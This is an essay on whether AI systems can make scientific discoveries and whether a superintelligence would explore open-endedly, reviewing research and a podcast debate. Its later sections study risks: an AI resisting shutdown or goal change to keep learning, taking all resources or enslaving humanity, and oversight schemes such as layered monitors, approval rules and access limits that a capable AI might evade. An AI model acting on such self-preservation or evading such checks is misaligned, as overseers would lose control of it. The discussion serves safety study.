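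Brand used a language model to measure how similar the titles and abstracts of 380,000 arXiv papers from 2015 to 2025 were to their closest matches from the month before. The similarity rose gradually throughout the period, including the years before ChatGPT. The only abrupt change was in research on language processing, immediately after ChatGPT's release. Brand thinks this happened because researchers in that field switched to studying language models, which would not show that language models were giving everyone the same ideas. Part of the gradual rise could also be an artefact of sample size. If his monthly samples grew along with arXiv, each paper was compared with more papers, so its closest matches would be more similar even if the range of topics stayed the same.

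The narrowing so far is therefore modest, and its cause is uncertain. The experiments on models themselves are more worrying, but they used models from 2025 or earlier, so we can't use them to judge the variety of ideas produced by the model behind OpenAI's manuscripts.

### Solving, choosing and noticing

An AI system can contribute to a discovery by solving a stated problem, choosing which problem to work on, or noticing that an unexpected result matters. The evidence that AI systems can solve stated problems is now very strong. AlphaEvolve's constructions, the software vulnerabilities and the machine-checked proofs all came from systems that had a clear task and a reliable way to check whether they had completed it.

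The human part of such work can be easy to miss. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly all its manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland told the magazine that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model. But even if the claim is true, somebody had to assemble 4,000 problems worth solving. Cunningham and Rush similarly argue that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

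There is much less evidence that AI systems choose good problems, and most of it concerns small choices within a larger task. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks its next feature, but only to write better code. An Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician chose the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it, leaving Claude to choose only the mathematics.

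OpenAI's manuscripts may contain a stronger example. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, the model can find new problems that it can solve. It is harder to establish whether those problems will lead to further discoveries, and doing so may take decades.

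Fleming noticed something important in his mouldy dish, and so did Mojica in DNA repeats, which he kept working on though they had no known purpose. The systems in this section give little evidence about whether AI can notice such things, because nobody designed them to show it. If a program failed to multiply matrices faster but behaved in some strange and revealing way, AlphaEvolve's evaluation function would give it a low score.

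Kosmos, a research system from the company Edison Scientific, comes closer, because it explores a dataset with only a broad goal and can find patterns that nobody asked about. In 2025, independent scientists judged nearly 80% of the statements in its reports to be accurate, but less than 60% of those that interpreted several findings together. The company also warned that Kosmos often follows up results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

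An archive can partly make up for this. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every working agent and may return to any of them later, so it doesn't have to identify the promising ones. That is practical with 80 agents and an automatic test. Scientific journals also keep odd results, including the repeats that Ishino reported in 1987, but laboratories can't follow up all of them, so researchers have to guess which ones are worth years of work.

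Researchers could test AI systems on such guesses by giving a system unpublished laboratory records that contain a real anomaly, asking it an unrelated question about them, and checking whether it mentions the anomaly and suggests a sensible way to follow it up. The records would have to be unpublished because any current model has been trained on accounts of penicillin and CRISPR. They would also have to include plenty of anomalies caused by dirt or faulty equipment, so that a system couldn't pass by flagging everything.

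## Would an advanced AI explore without a fixed goal?

People set most of the problems that today's AI systems work on. An open-ended search keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed final target. Kenneth Stanley led OpenAI's Open-Endedness Team from 2020 to 2022, according to Doom Debates' *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead* (2025). He expects a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, to choose its own directions according to what it finds interesting. In January 2025 he argued about this with Liron Shapira, a podcast host who campaigns for a pause in AI development.

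The two men were arguing about whether a very capable AI has to explore, whether it would value exploring for its own sake, and whether that would make it any safer. These questions could have different answers, since an AI might explore constantly but only to get something else it wants.

### Interests instead of goals

Stanley regards natural evolution and human civilisation as the only two great open-ended processes, and neither has a fixed goal. Organisms have to survive and reproduce, but he calls this a constraint rather than an objective, because the first cell could already do both. He thinks open-ended creativity is the most distinctive feature of human intelligence, so an AI without it couldn't be superintelligent.

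He then applies his argument about stepping stones to superintelligence. It would have better hypotheses than people do, but it would still have to test them, and each result would reveal only the next few steps. He thinks it would understand this and so wouldn't organise itself around distant goals. He says humans might already be at or near the limit of what anyone can achieve by setting a goal and planning towards it, though he isn't sure.

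Shapira thinks foresight is a matter of degree. Stanley agreed that people pursue goals better than chimpanzees do, and Shapira saw no reason for the improvement to stop with humans. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent planner could work out what it needed and skip many of the stepping stones that people had to find by exploring.

One problem with Stanley's argument is that his two examples are populations, not individual minds. Civilisation has no final goal, but many of the people and companies in it do. BASF was trying to make ammonia, and Edison's laboratory was trying to make a light bulb. Even if large-scale discovery requires people to go in many directions, each of them can be pursuing a goal. Stanley needs a further reason to think that a single AI would have no overriding goal. It might run many different searches at once for the sake of one goal, as a drug company does.

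### Building a computer in 1844

Stanley and Shapira disagreed about why an imaginary inventor who set out to build a computer in 1844, about a century before ENIAC, would fail. Stanley said that someone aiming directly at a computer would have no reason to do the research that led to vacuum tubes. Shapira said that the inventor would fail only for lack of intelligence. He thinks a superintelligence in the early 19th century could have skipped vacuum tubes and built a modern electronic computer on the first attempt.

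In 1844, Charles Babbage was already trying to build a computer, the Analytical Engine, which he had been designing for about ten years. The design was mechanical, with a store for numbers, a "mill" for arithmetic and punched cards for instructions, and it could repeat steps or choose between them based on earlier results. Ada Lovelace had published a program for it in 1843. Babbage expected it to do about 60 additions a minute, which is close to the speed of Konrad Zuse's relay computer a century later.

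Babbage never built the Analytical Engine. The British government stopped funding his simpler calculating machine, the Difference Engine, in 1842, before he had finished it. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating part of a later version from his 1840s design. The museum used parts no more precise than engineers of his time could make, and the machine worked. This suggests that money and management held him back more than any missing invention. The evidence is only indirect, though, because the Analytical Engine would have been much more complicated.

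Zuse's computer is a better test of the claim about vacuum tubes, because it worked without any. It used more than 2,000 relays, which are electromagnetic switches. Telegraph engineers had relays by 1844, but nobody had thought of using them for logic. George Boole published his algebra of logic in 1847, and in 1937 Claude Shannon showed how circuits of switches could carry it out. A planner with enough foresight could have worked this out with pencil and paper up to 90 years earlier, which supports Shapira.

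Making the relays reliable would have been harder. If each relay had a 1% chance of being faulty on a given day, the chance that all 2,000 worked would be about two in a billion. With a one in 10,000 chance, all of them would work on 82% of days. Telephone companies had spent decades learning to mass-produce good relays, with no thought of computers. A superintelligence might have learned much faster, but it would still have needed factories and tests.

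A fast electronic computer would have required new physics too. In 1844 nobody knew about electrons or had noticed a current crossing a vacuum from a hot wire. The evidence at the time fit many theories of electricity, so even a superintelligence would probably have had to experiment. But it could have chosen its experiments well, and once it had a slow relay computer, a faster switch would have been an obvious next goal and easy to test. That route might have taken years instead of a century. So Stanley is probably right that experiments were unavoidable, but this doesn't show that the inventor had to explore without a goal.

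The thought experiment also makes foresight look easier than it is, because we give the inventor the idea of a computer. Babbage reached that idea from the problem of calculating mathematical tables. Antikythera's *Interlude The Prehistory of Computation* traces it to another source, the hope that a formal language could settle every dispute by calculation, even about the existence of God. That project failed, but computer science grew out of what was left of it. An ambitious goal can therefore produce useful stepping stones even if nobody reaches it.

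### Novel but learnable

"Interesting" is too vague a word to settle what a superintelligence would do. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a more precise definition of open-endedness. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or scientific papers, and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

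$$\text{Novel: for all } t<T \text{ there is a } T'>T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnable: for all } t<t'<T,\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Here is an example with made-up errors.

| Artifacts seen so far | Error on the 20th | Error on the 30th | Error on the 40th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The errors grow along each row, so there is always something less predictable to come. They also shrink down each column, so studying the earlier artifacts makes later ones easier to predict.

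The screen of static that can distract a novelty-seeking AI fails this test because an observer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely. After that, no pattern is more surprising than another. If the television keeps switching to unrelated channels, the observer may keep being surprised, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, kept finding strategies that expert players found surprising and could learn from. An observer who already knew the perfect way to play would never have found those strategies novel. An agent called AdA, which learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, showed new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to run out.

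Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended. By definition, such an AI does a wide range of tasks better than any human, and people acquire new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. They think training on a fixed collection of human data alone is unlikely to give an AI this ability. A suitable collection could exist in principle, but they doubt anyone could gather it efficiently in advance, because an open-ended system has to keep adapting to what it has already produced.

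This is a good argument that a superhuman AI would have to explore, but not that it would lack a goal. AlphaGo counts as open-ended under the definition even though its training rewarded it only for winning. An AI with a single goal could also count if it kept inventing better ways to achieve it.

The argument also doesn't establish that the discoveries would continue forever. An AI could outperform people at every task and then run out of new ideas. Or it could advance so far that people no longer learned anything from its work. It would then stop being open-ended for human observers, even as it became more capable. Some of the mathematicians who couldn't follow OpenAI's proofs may already be unable to learn from AI's work in their own field.

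### Exploring as a means to something else

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, agree that it would investigate things it didn't understand, but they deny that it would need to enjoy doing so. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares curiosity to opening a car door. People open car doors to go somewhere, and wouldn't want a drug that made opening them delightful.

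In their view, an AI could decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, which is how much it expects learning something to improve later decisions. It would weigh that value against the time and other resources needed to learn it.

Suppose a research team can use an established method worth 10 units, or a new one worth 50 if it works and nothing if it fails. The team gives the new method a 10% chance of working, so it is worth only 5 on average, and without more information they should choose the established one. Now suppose an experiment could show for certain whether the new method works. The team would switch in 10% of cases and otherwise stay with the established method, so the average result would be

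$$0.1 \times 50 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$$

The information is worth $14-10=4$ units, so the team should do the experiment if it takes less than that to run, even though it will probably show that the new method is useless. An experiment that gave the right answer only 80% of the time would be worth 1.4 units. A positive result would raise the chance that the new method works from 10% to 31%, which is still enough to justify switching.

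A planner can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop exploring. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might use up one galaxy trying different cheesecakes until further improvements became tiny. It would then keep making the best one until the end of time, without getting bored.

To see how this works, suppose that designs vary in quality, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. After $n$ trials, the best design found so far has an average quality of $100n/(n+1)$, and one more trial adds an average of

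$$\frac{100}{(n+1)(n+2)}$$

The tenth trial adds about 0.9, and the hundredth adds only about 0.01. If each trial costs 50 units and the planner will use the best design 1,000 times, it should plan to stop after 44 trials. If it will use the design a million times, it should plan to stop after 1,413, so a thousand times as many uses justifies only about 32 times as many trials.

But this result assumes that a best possible design exists. Suppose instead that quality has no upper limit and the best design after $n$ trials has a quality of about $10\sqrt{n}$. The planner should then do about 10,000 trials for a design it will use 1,000 times, and ten billion for one it will use a million times. Cheesecake probably has an upper limit, but technology as a whole might not have one that any planner would reach soon. If so, a superintelligence with a fixed goal could explore for so long that an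 observer couldn't distinguish it from the kind that Stanley expects.

### When nobody knows the odds

The research team could calculate the value of its experiment because it knew the chance of success and the size of the reward. Economists call it "Knightian uncertainty" when nobody can put a number on the odds. Hughes and colleagues say, somewhat loosely, that an open-ended system keeps its observers in this state.

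If the chance of success is $p$ and the other numbers stay the same, perfect information is worth $40p$ units for any $p$ up to 20%, so an experiment that costs 1 unit is worth doing only if $p$ is above 2.5%. Someone who knows only that $p$ is between 0.1% and 10% can't tell whether the experiment is worth doing.

Some decision rules can be used without knowing the odds, but they lead to different choices. A planner who guards against the worst case should skip the experiment, because the worst result is 9 with it and 10 without it. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret should run it, because the experiment wastes only 1 unit if the new method fails, whereas ignoring a method that works would forgo 39. But a planner following the second rule would also have to investigate a thousand other odd findings if each had some imaginable use that large, and the rule doesn't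 help in choosing among them.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could learn from past surprises. It may have no particular reason to expect treasure under an oddly coloured patch of ground, but it could learn how often such oddities prove useful and check them whenever doing so takes few resources. If one odd finding in 1,000 led to something worth 5,000 units, the average odd finding would be worth 5 units, and the AI could sensibly spend up to that much on each without knowing which would prove valuable.

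This answer works well when there is a long record of similar cases, but much less well when successes are rare. If an AI had checked 1,000 unusual findings and none had been useful, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to three in 1,000. The average value of checking one could then be anywhere from zero to 15 units. A finding's value may also take decades to emerge, as it did with the CRISPR repeats in bacterial DNA.

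Following interests doesn't remove this difficulty. In the debate, Stanley said that scientists don't try things at random and are well informed about what might be worth pursuing. But if their interests are well informed, they include a rough guess about where discoveries are likely. Interests have the advantage of letting people act on that guess without stating the odds, but the guess can still be wrong. An AI would have to get its interests from human examples or its own experience, just as Yudkowsky and Soares's planner would have to get its estimates from somewhere.

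### Valuing discovery for its own sake

An AI that explored only as a means to another goal might do the same research for a long time as one that valued discovery for its own sake. They would behave differently once exploring conflicted with something else. The first would stop when it expected the results to be worth less than the resources they required, while the second would continue, perhaps sacrificing something that people wanted.

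Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would most likely treat exploration purely as a means, because this is the most efficient way to explore. They add that an AI with a basic drive towards curiosity might replace that drive with a calculation. But their argument about changing goals implies that it would do this only if its curiosity were a habit that served other goals. They say that an AI that wanted to fill the universe with titanium cubes would refuse to start valuing happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to become one that stopped exploring.

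The outcome may therefore depend on what developers happen to instil during training. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models could come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They also concede that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what to investigate, but they don't think these instincts would closely resemble human curiosity. Stanley said that an AI without interests could not be superintelligent, but he didn't show why an interest in discovery would have to be more than a means to some other goal.

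### Would a curious AI be safe?

In the debate, Stanley called open-endedness "a different kind of danger" and said people neglect it because they think only about AIs that pursue goals. He wouldn't give a probability of catastrophe, but he said it wasn't zero and that the risk was a large part of why he had stopped working on AI.

Stanley did offer one reason to expect less extreme behaviour. Shapira suggested that a superintelligence that became interested in going to Pluto might enslave humanity to get there. Stanley answered that it would have many other interests, and that by taking such an extreme step for one, it would lose too many opportunities to pursue the rest.

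This is not very reassuring, because the AI would be protecting its own other interests, and people would benefit only if those interests included their welfare. Having many interests also doesn't limit the total resources the AI takes. An AI with 1,000 interests that took 0.1% of the world's resources for each would take everything.

Many interests also depend on the same things, such as energy, computing power and not being switched off. The idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same means is called instrumental convergence. Stanley rejected this idea for superintelligence because he didn't expect a superintelligence to organise itself around goals. But an AI that only wanted to keep learning would learn less if somebody switched it off, so it would have a reason to avoid that even without a fixed goal.

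He tentatively suggested that people should approve an AI's biggest decisions, probably forever. For example, an AI would have to ask before using half of all available resources to build an enormous particle accelerator. This rule could stop one conspicuous project if the AI obeyed it, but it would do less to limit thousands of small decisions that together used the same amount.

### What open-ended training could produce

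A designer can also use open-ended search to create an AI. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes what the designer wants, what the program rewards and what the resulting agents want. In ordinary machine learning, the first two are usually close, because someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is often only a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something valuable.

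Evolution shows how much agents' wants can differ from the reward. It favoured survival and reproduction, but it produced people who use birth control and eat more sugar than is good for them. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that this isn't always bad, since much of what people value, including art and justice, comes from caring about more than reproduction. But a process without a final goal can still produce agents with strong goals of their own, so open-ended training doesn't protect against the kind of AI that Shapira fears.

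They compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but can't choose the products. Attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great damage to wildlife and had no effect on the pest.

One proposed experiment would measure how predictable an open-ended search is. Researchers would run the search for a while, copy it several times, and continue each copy with different random events. If the copies produced similar results, designers might be able to steer the search through its starting conditions, but if the results differed widely, they would have to monitor it constantly.

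Another research problem is what Ecoffet and colleagues call "selective discovery", finding good results without ever trying a catastrophic one. In a simple version, a program would have to find as many new behaviours for a robot as it can without ever letting the robot hit a wall. This is feasible if dangerous options resemble one another closely enough for the program to recognise them beforehand. Avoiding an invention whose danger nobody had imagined would be much harder. Ecoffet and colleagues say they can make few confident recommendations.

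### Controlling something designed to surprise

*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same definition of open-endedness as Hughes and colleagues. It concludes that if a system will always go on to produce less predictable artifacts, developers can't check in advance that everything it makes will be safe. A fixed reward at least gives developers some idea of what an AI will try to do, so a superintelligence that followed its interests could be harder to predict than one with a known goal.

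Some things about its output may still be predictable. We can be fairly confident that a laboratory that keeps no dangerous viruses won't accidentally release one, even though nobody can predict its next discovery. Limits on what a system can access may therefore be more dependable than forecasts of what it will think of. These limits would protect people less well from a superintelligence that could get around them.

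Sheth and colleagues also warn that safety tests can go out of date as the system changes, and that parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. The cause of a failure may be hard to trace, because a small early change can have large effects later and nobody can easily reproduce the system's whole history.

They describe a trade-off between safety, speed and novelty. Suppose a system produces 10,000 designs a day and experts can review 100. The developers can slow the system to 100 designs a day, leave 99% of the designs unreviewed, or restrict it to familiar designs that a computer can check. An artist might accept unreviewed results, but a drug company could not.

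One of their proposals is to oversee the system in layers. A program that needs little computing power would examine everything and pass suspicious results to a program that needs more, or to a person. Other AI systems could help by explaining the results or arguing about them in front of a human judge. The whole approach depends on the first layer recognising a danger that may be unlike anything in its training.

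Another proposal is to let the system explore only within a limited distance of results that people know to be safe. If every approved result became a new starting point, this rule would slow the exploration without limiting where it could end up. With steps of up to one unit, the system could be 50 units from where it began after 50 steps. Keeping the original starting point would limit how far the system could go, but would also rule out many useful discoveries.

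Developers could also cap the complexity of the results so that people can understand them. Hughes and colleagues similarly want systems that teach people about their discoveries, because people can't give informed guidance about something they don't understand. But a cap set at the limit of human understanding would rule out many of the discoveries people might want a superintelligence for.

Sheth and colleagues also suggest using a second open-ended AI to search for harmful results that the first might produce. This could give useful warning, but the second AI would have to invent dangerous things to warn people about them, so it would need at least as much protection as the first.

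Some people consider safety work on open-ended AI systems premature because current systems are too weak to do much harm. That has become harder to believe since AI systems began finding large numbers of flaws in widely used software. Others might argue that safety measures are pointless because open-ended systems are inherently uncontrollable. If a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, that is a reason not to build one.
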